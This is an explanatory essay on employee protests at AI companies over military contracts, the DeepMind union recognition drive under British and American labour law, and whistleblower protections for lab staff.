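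Unlike those who signed the other letters, the signatories of the Amazon letter asked for a permanent role. They wanted working groups of non-managers to have real influence over how their parts of the company used AI and over any layoffs linked to it. Such groups would resemble German works councils. The signatories also asked Amazon to run its data centres on clean energy and not to let its AI be used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

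Amazon does not appear to have set up the groups. A list of demands covering climate, jobs and deportation probably attracts more signatures than any single demand would, but a company can easily answer it with a list of things it is already doing. Anonymity protected the signatories from retaliation, but it also kept managers from knowing whether anyone they would hate to lose had signed.

### Two letters about the Pentagon

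In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. By 27 February, the day of the deadline, more than 200 employees of those two companies had signed an open letter backing Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Almost 400 of the first 450 or so signatories were from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The total eventually approached a thousand, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports.

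The signatories of the letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", believed the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and that this would work "only if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). That reasoning holds if each company would rather refuse as long as its rival also refuses, because then each needs only reassurance that the other will. It fails if each company would most like to win the contract its rival has turned down, because then each does better by giving in, whatever the other does, like the firm in Scholz's pollution example.

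When OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, some of its employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The employees' protests may have improved OpenAI's terms, though the boycott probably helped too.

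Google's employees wrote to Pichai again on 27 April 2026, this time asking him to refuse all classified work. Google already had a deal for the Pentagon to use Gemini, and the Pentagon now wanted it on classified networks too. The employees argued that Google could not know what the military did with its models on those networks, so refusing was the only way to ensure nobody used them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. More than 600 signed, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

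Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter must have arrived when the negotiations were nearly over. About a thousand people had signed the letter by early May, or about one in 190 of Alphabet's employees, compared with one in 20 for the Maven letter.

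The deal allows "any lawful purpose". It includes a statement that nobody should use the technology for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this does not bind the Pentagon. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, concluded that Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave firmer protection against some kinds of surveillance, although OpenAI had published only part of it.

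Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Several employees left over the following months, including a director who said that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins 2026, in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*) and Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer whose own project was to make electricity grids more efficient. Liguori stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Others at DeepMind worked on the union drive.

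| Protest | Main demand | Numbers | Company's response | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 signatures, about a dozen resignations | Let the contract expire and published AI principles | Google left Maven, but dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | End the contract with Israel | Dozens at the sit-ins | About 50 dismissals | The contract continues |
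| Microsoft, 2024–25 | End business with the Israeli military | Over 1,000 signatures, small sit-ins | Several dismissals, then a partial cut-off after press reports | One unit lost some services |
| Amazon, November 2025 | Non-managers' groups on AI, clean energy, limits on use | Over 1,000 anonymous signatures | No public concession | None visible |
| Google and OpenAI, "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 signatures | Both companies signed Pentagon deals | OpenAI promised to revise some terms |
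| Google, April 2026 | Refuse classified work | Over 600 signatures at first, later about 1,000 | Signed the deal the same day | None on the contract, several resignations |

### What made Maven different?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that AI researchers won their early successes because they shared a culture and because companies could not easily replace them. He quotes Hassabis, who told an interviewer in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were not enough of them to meet demand. In 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the end of Google's weapons pledge.

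Belfield expected universities to train many more AI specialists, which would weaken employees' bargaining power unless demand grew as fast. He also doubted that a larger workforce would be as united. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that staff had indeed lost much of their leverage, mainly because of layoffs and cost-cutting. One of them, who had resigned over Maven, said companies now think AI may be able to replace engineers.

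That former employee also said Google had made organising harder after Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Belfield had listed company mailing lists and chat rooms among the activists' main assets, but the company owned them. In 2026 a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had never heard of the April letter.

The small size of the Maven contract must have helped too. Google's $15 million was less than 0.01 per cent of Alphabet's revenue over the same period. Microsoft's concession was also small, since it gave up only part of one customer's business. But Google risked more than the immediate payment in 2018, because its sales team saw Maven as a way into much larger contracts.

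By 2026, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms could lose more than the contract itself. When Anthropic did so, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google sells to many government agencies and businesses that work with them, so its managers had reason to fear the same treatment.

Press attention seems to help protests most when it reveals something specific. In both the Maven and Microsoft cases, a secret came out that embarrassed the company. The April 2026 letter also got wide coverage, but mostly about a disagreement that was already public. Revelations like the one that prompted Microsoft to act are less likely under a classified contract, because the company itself may not know what the customer is doing.

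Rivals who were ready to take the work don't fully explain the later failures, since Google had rivals for Maven too and still gave it up. But competitors clearly affect whether a protest changes anything beyond one company. Other contractors took over the drone work, and the Israeli unit reportedly had another cloud provider in mind. In 2026 rivals also gave Google's managers an excuse, since OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted similar terms.

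Perhaps the biggest difference was what Google's managers had to give up. Google had historically avoided most military work, so employees in 2018 were defending the status quo. Belfield draws on a theory of veto players, people or groups whose agreement is necessary for any change to the status quo. He suggests that the Pentagon and Google's managers thought only they had to agree, then discovered that the employees mattered too. By April 2026 working with the Pentagon was the status quo, so the employees were asking for a change and needed the managers' agreement.

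Six famous cases cannot show which of these factors mattered most, especially since several changed at the same time. But they are evidence against the idea that a protest will win if it gathers enough signatures. Microsoft's protesters gathered perhaps a third as many signatures as Google's did over Maven, and won a little. The letter by employees of Google and OpenAI drew almost as many signatures as the Microsoft protesters did, and won a promise from only one of the two companies.

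### Would a few famous names be enough?

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes the several months that Alex Turner, a research scientist there, spent trying to stop the Pentagon deal. Turner believed from the start that mass protest no longer worked. Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care a great deal if ten who were hard to replace did, or even one.

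Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures from colleagues on a private petition to Dean and recruited several senior employees willing to back a stand. In March 2026 Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, along with staff from Google and OpenAI acting in a personal capacity.

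Turner also drafted a 25-page proposal, with contract language and a review body, to give Dean something definite to ask for. The chief scientist would appoint the body, and Google's cloud business would have two of its seven seats. The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days. Managers could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would reveal that they had.

Dean did not take up the idea of heading the body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment from them. Google signed the deal a few weeks later. Turner left, and Dean left in the summer, although Turner notes that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

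This was not a fair test of the theory, because there is no sign that Dean threatened to resign. A case in South Korea provides some evidence for the theory. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading technical university, over a centre it had set up with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons. Fifty people were enough, but they acted together and in public, and KAIST may have given up little if it had never planned to build such weapons.

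In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, a military contract, after staff protests in 2018. The court brief added to their worries that Google might do so again. Employees can apparently make their company look like an unreliable supplier even when they cannot change its policy. These worries did not stop the deal, and they may have encouraged the Pentagon to insist on terms that gave Google no veto.

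Google may still turn down some weapons work. Turner reports that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review. Such a review can catch a project whose purpose is obvious from the tender, but it is much less useful for a general-purpose model on a classified network, where Google never learns what the model is used for.

### Should engineers have a say in military policy?

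The companies and the Pentagon have a serious argument that military policy should be left to the government, which voters choose, the legislature can restrain and courts can hold to the law. Nobody elected Google's engineers, and a supplier that can decide which lawful operations its software supports gains some of the power to make that policy. Pentagon officials say that "all lawful uses" gives them flexibility in different situations while keeping them within American law and military procedures, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Altman made a similar point in remarks reported by Fortune (2026), calling it "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

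The employees reply that lawful uses of the technology can still be dangerous because the relevant laws predate it. For example, American agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers. This was a limited threat to privacy when people had to read all the data, but an AI system can combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The employees also don't trust the government to obey the law. Shortly before the April letter, President Trump threatened to bomb every bridge and power plant in Iran, which experts told The Washington Post would violate international law.

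Turner argues that even if AI companies must help democracies stay ahead of authoritarian states, it does not follow that they should accept whatever terms a democratic government proposes. A company could supply missile defence, for example, while refusing to supply untargeted surveillance. Google could also have signed and then lobbied Congress for legal limits.

Much depends on whether employees want to refuse work or to supervise it. If a company declines a military contract, the government can still buy from someone else, and voters lose nothing they were entitled to. Employees asked for this kind of refusal in both the Maven letter and the April 2026 letter. Anthropic's terms went further and would have limited what the Pentagon could do with a product it had bought. But buyers routinely accept such conditions, and the Pentagon was free to reject these and did.

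The democratic objection has more force against "We Will Not Be Divided", because its signatories wanted the leading suppliers to refuse together. If they had succeeded, the government might have had nowhere else to buy a comparable model, and a small group of companies and their staff would in effect have set national policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Congress could still have overruled them by passing a law, which would at least have required a public vote. The Pentagon could change the wording of its contracts without one.

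The objection also assumes that the employees and the government belong to the same democracy. Many of the people who build Google's models work in London, and Liguori is an Italian citizen. They can't vote in American or Israeli elections, so they can hardly be expected to leave the matter to the representatives elected there.

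## Can the staff of an AI lab form a union, and what could it bargain over?

AI lab employees have come closest to forming a recognised union in London, where many of Google's AI researchers work. Google's managers can ignore a petition, but they would have to negotiate with a recognised union. British law can force an unwilling employer to recognise a union, and Parliament has recently made recognition easier to win. But the law can compel negotiation only over pay, hours and holidays, and the organisers mostly want to discuss military contracts. American law opens more subjects to bargaining but excludes many of the senior staff whose objections would matter most.

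### The drive at Google DeepMind

By April 2025, about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), according to Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025), which cited the Financial Times. Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons two months earlier. The Decoder reported that five employees had already resigned and that the union described the staff's concerns as ethical rather than financial. An unnamed employee wrote in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* that Google had dropped the pledge without input from DeepMind's safety and responsibility team, then ignored a petition from several hundred staff.

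Anyone in Britain can join a union without their employer's agreement, but recognition is harder to get. The CWU and another union, Unite, had already sought it at Google UK, the company's wider British business, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns their joint application. By May 2026 neither Google UK nor Google DeepMind had a recognised union, according to a spokesperson's statement in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

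In April 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. (A CWU press release, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), dates the vote to May.) Only union members took part, and the union did not announce how many there were. The result shows that the members were united, but it is weak evidence that most of the staff wanted a union.

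In early May the CWU wrote to Debbie Weinstein, a senior Google executive, asking the company to recognise it and Unite jointly, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026). The union gave Google ten working days to reply. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the staff wanted an end to Israeli and US military use of Google's AI, a right to refuse projects, the return of the weapons pledge and an independent ethics body. One researcher told Nolan that a seat "at the table" might mean a role in reviewing ethics or deployments, or even a place on Alphabet's board.

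Google declined to grant recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service. The offer started a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, and so delayed any attempt to force recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). The talks failed. According to Bot Mutiny, John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that Google had left them to its personnel staff, who treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google maintains that it acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

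On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). As of 1 December the staff were still waiting to vote. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, says the unions want to represent roughly 1,000 people in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office, though the two figures may cover different groups. Google has to give the CAC a list of everyone in the proposed group, with their job categories, within five working days of receiving the application, which would settle the group's size.

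### How Britain forces an employer to recognise a union

The statutory recognition procedure dates from 1999, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 has simplified it. The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) took on 23 new members in July 2026 to handle the changes, according to its *CAC Expanded to Support Employment Rights Act Changes* (2026). Its guide *Statutory Recognition* explains the process for applications made since 30 October 2026.

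A three-person panel decides each case. It has a chair, a member with experience of representing employers, and a member with experience of representing workers. The panel first checks that the application qualifies. The employer must have at least 21 workers, and the union must have some members in the group it wants to represent, known as the bargaining unit. Traditionally, union members must make up at least 10% of that unit, but the 2025 Act lets ministers lower the minimum to as little as 2%.

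The Act also abolished a harder test, under which a union had to show at this early stage that most of the unit would probably favour recognition. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked staff for signatures to prove this. Even under the old rules, the panels accepted most applications, including in the year to March 2026, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

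The union and the employer then try to agree on the bargaining unit. If they cannot, the panel chooses one, which must be compatible with effective management. A union with 400 supporters has a majority in a unit of 700 but not in a unit of 1,200, so an employer who expects to lose in the smaller unit has a reason to argue for the larger one.

The British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, belong to the same CWU branch as the DeepMind staff, and they got stuck at this stage in October 2026. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) explains that the two sides could not agree on whether to include managers in the bargaining unit, so the question went to a CAC hearing.

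If more than half of the unit already belongs to the union, the panel may grant recognition without a ballot. Otherwise the staff vote, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast. Until the 2025 Act it also needed the support of at least 40% of the whole unit. If DeepMind's unit had 1,000 people, of whom 160 voted in favour and 140 against, the union would win under the new rule but would have lost under the old one, which required 400 votes in favour. The organisers told Steinhorn that they hope more than half the office will vote. They have good reason to, because a union that only 16% of the staff had voted for would have a legal right to negotiate but little bargaining power.

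It has also become harder for employers to dilute a union's support by hiring more workers. In 2023 the GMB union withdrew an application at Amazon's Coventry warehouse, accusing the company of hiring more than a thousand extra people for this purpose. It tried again and lost the ballot in 2024 by 28 votes. Employers must now supply a list of the workers who were in the bargaining unit on the day the application arrived, which makes hiring after that day much less useful.

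Once the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) has accepted a union's application, that union cannot apply again for substantially the same unit for three years, even if the application fails. Cases can also be slow. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the CAC's *Recognition Decision* (2026), which went against the union, came more than a year later.

### A right to enter the building

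Unions used to have no general right to enter a workplace where the employer had not recognised them. Since the end of October 2026 they have been able to ask an employer for access to meet, recruit and organise its staff, in person or online, and the CAC can impose terms if the employer refuses. They may not use this access to organise a strike.

Google reached an agreement almost immediately with Prospect, a union that represents many engineers and scientists. The agreement lets Prospect speak to Google employees across the UK, according to *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026). *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agreement includes Google's offices in King's Cross.

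Prospect is not one of the two unions behind the DeepMind application, and an access agreement requires Google to let it in but not to bargain with it. Still, DeepMind's staff may end up with a choice of unions, the kind of rivalry that Ayres and Braithwaite favoured. That choice could also hurt the union drive, because the CAC normally has to reject an application if the employer already recognises another independent union for some of the same workers. A company can therefore sometimes block one union's application by recognising another union on terms the company prefers. Google has given no sign of planning this.

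### Pay, hours and holidays

DeepMind first tried to persuade staff that unions were undemocratic, employees told Steinhorn. It now argues that staff can bargain only over hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts the company signs or which technologies they work on.

Google is right on the narrow legal point. When the CAC imposes recognition, the employer must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, and "pay" here excludes pensions. The list is short because the Labour government of 1999 wanted employers and unions to make their own agreements and was willing to impose only a minimum on those who would not. The 2025 Act made recognition easier to win but added no subjects to the list. The unions' petition at Google UK asked to bargain over the same three subjects.

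Imposed recognition also doesn't guarantee a deal on those three subjects. If the two sides cannot agree on how to negotiate, the CAC sets a procedure that the courts can enforce. Google would then have to attend meetings and respond to the union's claims, but it could keep rejecting them.

The staff want to bargain over more than this. In an email to colleagues on the day of the application, the organisers asked for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". The employee who wrote for ZNetwork expected the union to negotiate over military contracts and redundancies caused by automation. The union can bargain over these subjects only if Google agrees. British law allows a voluntary agreement to cover them, and the two sides can still make one after an application has gone to the CAC. The threat of imposed recognition might persuade Google to accept broader bargaining, but a company that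 expects to lose the ballot may equally wait for it and concede only the minimum.

Recognition would also bring rights that matter more at an AI lab than holidays do, though none would give staff a veto. The unions could appoint safety representatives and would have a right to information they need for bargaining. Google would have to consult them about training, and before making 20 or more people redundant at the site.

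A strike is the other way to widen the agenda, but in Britain the wording of the demand matters. The law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as employment terms, working conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 technicians at the BBC threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was a political protest, not a trade dispute, and stopped them. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become a trade dispute if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

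The DeepMind staff's demand for a right to refuse projects closely resembles Denning's suggestion. Because it concerns what an employee can be made to do, a strike over it would more likely be lawful than a strike to end Google's contract with the Israeli military. It might still be unlawful, because the House of Lords later warned that a union cannot turn any political aim into a trade dispute merely by asking the employer to write it into contracts. A court might ask whether the staff really wanted to be excused from the work or wanted nobody to do it, and several of them have publicly said they want nobody to do it.

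Computer Weekly reports that DeepMind staff around the world have considered "research strikes", in which they would withhold work likely to improve products such as Gemini but continue their other work. In Britain this would count as industrial action, and a union would need to win a postal or electronic ballot before calling such a strike.

### Whom American law leaves out

OpenAI, Anthropic and most of Google's AI staff are in the United States, where, according to official figures that Steinhorn cites, only 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union. A DeepMind employee told her that American colleagues worry more about AI's risk to humanity than about military contracts. The employee also said that some people at Anthropic had become interested in organising, partly over who controls the company.

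The main statute, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, gives employees the right to form a union, to bargain through it, and to act together over their working conditions even if they have no union, which is called concerted activity. An employer that dismisses employees for exercising these rights breaks the law. Workers normally get a union by showing that 30% of a bargaining unit is interested and then winning a majority of the votes cast in an election run by the National Labor Relations Board.

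The Act does not protect supervisors. Whatever their job title, someone counts as a supervisor if they use independent judgement in exercising any one of a dozen powers over other employees, such as hiring, disciplining, promoting or assigning work, or if they can effectively recommend such decisions. In a 2006 case about nurses in charge of hospital shifts, the Board held that directing other people's work makes someone a supervisor only if they are accountable for how well it is done.

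Courts have added a second exclusion, for managers who shape an employer's policy. In 1980, the Supreme Court applied it to the professors of Yeshiva University in New York. The professors could not individually dismiss anyone, but together they largely decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this made them managers, so the university did not have to bargain with their union. Justice William Brennan objected that the university deferred to the professors because they were experts, not because they represented management.

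Under the ruling, researchers who gain more say over AI could lose their right to a union. If a lab gave its scientists real authority over which models to release, its lawyers could argue that those scientists were now managers with no right to unionize, an argument that would not be available to a lab that ignored its scientists.

The Court did set a limit that helps most lab employees, which is that professionals who only exercise judgement within their assigned projects are not managers. The majority gave the example of engineers who lead a project team, whom the Board had treated as employees even though they planned the work and evaluated the team's other members.

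### What an American lab would have to discuss

An American employer must bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". The third category covers much more than the British list, including discipline, workloads and safety at work. Either side can raise other subjects, but neither can hold up the contract by insisting on them.

The Supreme Court limited what employers must bargain over in *First National Maintenance* (1981). A cleaning company cancelled its contract with a nursing home in a dispute over the fee and dismissed the cleaners, who had recently voted for a union. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the cancellation, but did have to bargain over its effects on the cleaners, such as severance pay. An employer must bargain over a decision of this kind only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden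 on the business. The Court also said that some choices, including the type and design of a company's products, affect jobs too indirectly to require bargaining.

Releasing a model is a decision about a product, and selling it to the Pentagon is a decision about a customer, so the lab can clearly make both without bargaining with a union. The table applies the two countries' rules to the DeepMind staff's main concerns. No court has ruled on most of these concerns at an AI lab, so the American column is partly a prediction.

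| Subject | Bargaining that Britain can impose | Bargaining that American law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and hours | Yes | Yes |
| Job losses from automation | No, but the employer must consult on 20 or more redundancies | At least over the effects |
| A right to refuse projects | No | Probably, as a matter of assignments and discipline |
| An independent ethics body | No | Probably not |
| An end to military contracts | No | Almost certainly not |

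The right to refuse projects is the most promising ethical demand in both countries. An American lab would probably have to discuss it, and a British union could probably strike for it.

### Is a protest about a product protected?

American employees who protest without a union rely on the Act's words "mutual aid or protection". The Supreme Court read these words broadly in *Eastex* (1978). Workers at a Texas paper mill wanted to hand out a newsletter that attacked an anti-union provision in a proposed state constitution and criticised President Nixon for vetoing a rise in the minimum wage. The company objected that it had no control over either issue. The Court sided with the workers because employees can try to improve their position through politics as well as by negotiating with their own employer, and can act in support of workers elsewhere. But it warned that some causes would be too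 remote from employees' interests to be protected.

Concern for the public alone seems too remote from working conditions for the Act to protect. In 2004 the Board considered two nurses at a New York nursing home who had called a state hotline to report that the building was dangerously hot. It ruled that the Act did not protect the call, because the nurses were worried about their patients rather than their own working conditions. A lab employee who warns that a model could help terrorists is in much the same position. The nurses might have won if they had complained that the heat made their own work harder, as it must have.

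Staff who publicly attack their employer's product also risk lawful dismissal. During a pay dispute, television technicians in North Carolina handed out leaflets that called their station's programmes second-rate but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal in 1953 on the ground of disloyalty.

Employees dismissed for protesting have a stronger legal case if they protested partly on behalf of other workers. In 2020 Amazon dismissed two designers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, after they criticised its climate policy and invited colleagues to hear warehouse workers describe their fears about COVID-19. The Board's staff found merit in their complaint, and Amazon settled in 2021. The Google employees who signed the Maven letter would have had a weaker case if Google had dismissed them, because the letter was almost entirely about what the company should build.

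### A senior researcher objects to a release

Suppose a researcher at a lab in San Francisco leads a team of six that tests new models. She thinks the next model is unsafe and that the lab is about to release it anyway. Whether the lab can lawfully dismiss her for objecting depends on several facts unrelated to whether she is right.

Whether the National Labor Relations Act protects a team lead depends first on her powers over the team. If she decides who gets a rise, or if managers nearly always follow her recommendations on hiring, she is a supervisor and the Act does not protect her. If she plans the tests and reviews the code while someone else handles pay and discipline, she is probably protected, like the engineers the Supreme Court mentioned in *Yeshiva*. The lab might still argue that she is a manager, and therefore unprotected, if she sits on a committee whose advice on releases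 it usually takes.

An email from an ordinary employee to the chief executive is concerted activity if she speaks for her colleagues or is trying to get them to act together, but not if she writes purely on her own behalf.

The content of the objection also matters. Here are two letters that she and four of her team might sign:

- "The model gave useful answers to questions about nerve agents, and the company should not release it."
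- "The company has cut our testing time from six weeks to two. We are working nights, and we do not want to be blamed for approving a model that we had no time to check."

The first letter matters more to the public, but the Act probably doesn't cover it because it resembles the nurses' call to the hotline. The Act probably does cover the second letter, which is about hours, workload and the risk of unfair discipline. A careful employee would write the second letter and mention the nerve agents to explain why the workload matters.

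If the lab ignores them, the five could walk out together over their working conditions. The Act would normally protect them from dismissal, though the lab could hire permanent replacements. It would not protect them if they kept working for pay and refused only to work on the release, because American law treats this as an unprotected partial strike. A research strike like the one DeepMind staff have discussed would therefore be much riskier in California than an ordinary strike.

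The same researcher in London could belong to the union's bargaining unit, because British law has no general exclusion for supervisors. In America, the people whose resignations would most embarrass a lab are often too senior for the Act to cover. Jeff Dean, who Turner hoped would lead the resistance to Google's Pentagon deal, was far too senior for its protection.

### Committees that the company controls

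A lab might prefer to create its own staff council, which American law restricts because employers in the 1930s set up "company unions" that they controlled to keep out independent ones. The National Labor Relations Act forbids an employer to dominate or support any organisation that represents employees in dealing with the employer over pay, grievances or working conditions.

The rule also applies to well-meant schemes. Electromation, a small maker of electrical parts in Indiana, faced complaints in 1989 after it changed its attendance and pay policies. It set up five committees of workers and managers to discuss subjects such as absenteeism, smoking and pay. The company chose the committees' topics and size and paid workers for the time they spent on them. The Board ruled in 1992 that the committees were illegal, although the company had not known of any union drive when it proposed them.

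The ban applies only to committees that deal with working conditions, so a lab could create a staff committee that discusses only model safety. The lab could let employees elect the committee's members and give those members access to test results. But the committee could not discuss workloads, reprisals against people who raise concerns, or other working conditions that often contribute to safety problems. The lab could also abolish it at any time. American employees need a union contract to get a committee that managers cannot abolish, and the lab is not obliged to bargain over an ethics committee.

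### Organising without recognition

The Alphabet Workers Union has never tried to win a company-wide election at Google. It began with just over 200 members and the backing of the Communications Workers of America, and it asks members for 1% of their pay. Contractors and temporary staff can join, as can Google employees. Because the union does not need a majority, it can go beyond pay and hours to any cause its members choose, including military contracts, but Alphabet has no duty to respond.

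The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff also organises without recognition. American law protects the non-supervisory employees in such a group when they act together over working conditions, and under *Eastex* they can also support employees of other labs. If their campaign is purely ethical, they have no more protection than the nurses did.

The Alphabet Workers Union has sought recognition for some smaller groups, and one of these cases shows that a union can win every legal step and still get nothing. In April 2023 a YouTube Music team in Austin, Texas, voted 41 to 0 to join. The outsourcing company Cognizant formally employed them, but the Board had decided that Google controlled enough of their working conditions to be a joint employer. Google refused to bargain, and in January 2024 the Board ruled that its refusal was illegal. The next month, while some of the team were asking Austin's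 city council for support, they learned that Google's contract with Cognizant had ended and that they had lost their jobs.

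## What protects a lab employee who speaks out?

Labour law mainly protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, so a researcher who wants to warn outsiders about a dangerous model has to rely on whistleblower law. Most whistleblower laws are designed for people who report broken rules, such as an accountant who finds false invoices. A researcher who thinks her lab has tested a model too hastily may have no broken rule to report, because few laws specify how much testing is enough.

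An employee's contract may also stop her from speaking out. A confidentiality agreement forbids her to reveal information that isn't public, while a non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even if every fact she mentions is already public.

### The price of leaving OpenAI

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Piper wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was probably worth millions of dollars per person. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

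OpenAI backed down within a week. According to Quartz, the company said it had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would. It promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. But the threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because former employees couldn't know that it wouldn't. The exception for mutual promises probably mattered most for senior people, who were better placed to negotiate one.

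Whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that July, alleging that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. Senator Schatz's office noted in a letter that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and ban retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI did the same. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked for details of OpenAI's protections so they could judge whether the federal government should step in.

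### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The letter argued that current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the labs accountable while governments did not oversee them effectively, and that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because many AI risks were not yet regulated. It asked the labs to accept four principles:

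1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with someone's vested equity.
2. Current and former employees will have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
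4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. The signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous channel first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But they wanted staff to remain free to go straight to the public until the company created an adequate channel.

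In its response, reported in Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" but did not say it would adopt the principles.

### Which reports does the law protect?

Legislators have since written some of these ideas into law. The table compares the main rules with Britain's older whistleblowing law, which covers Google DeepMind's London staff.

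| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues who can investigate | A lawsuit, with court orders against retaliation and payment of legal fees |
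| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act from August 2026 | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | A breach of the AI Act, or one that is very likely to happen | The company or a public authority, and the public in some cases | Compensation and interim court orders, under each country's law |
| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Employees, agency workers and some contractors | A breach of a legal duty, or a danger to anyone's health or safety, among other things | The employer or a designated regulator, and the public under stricter conditions | Compensation from an employment tribunal, without a cap |
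| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025 | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

The federal bill does not appear to have become law. It had sponsors from both parties, but if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

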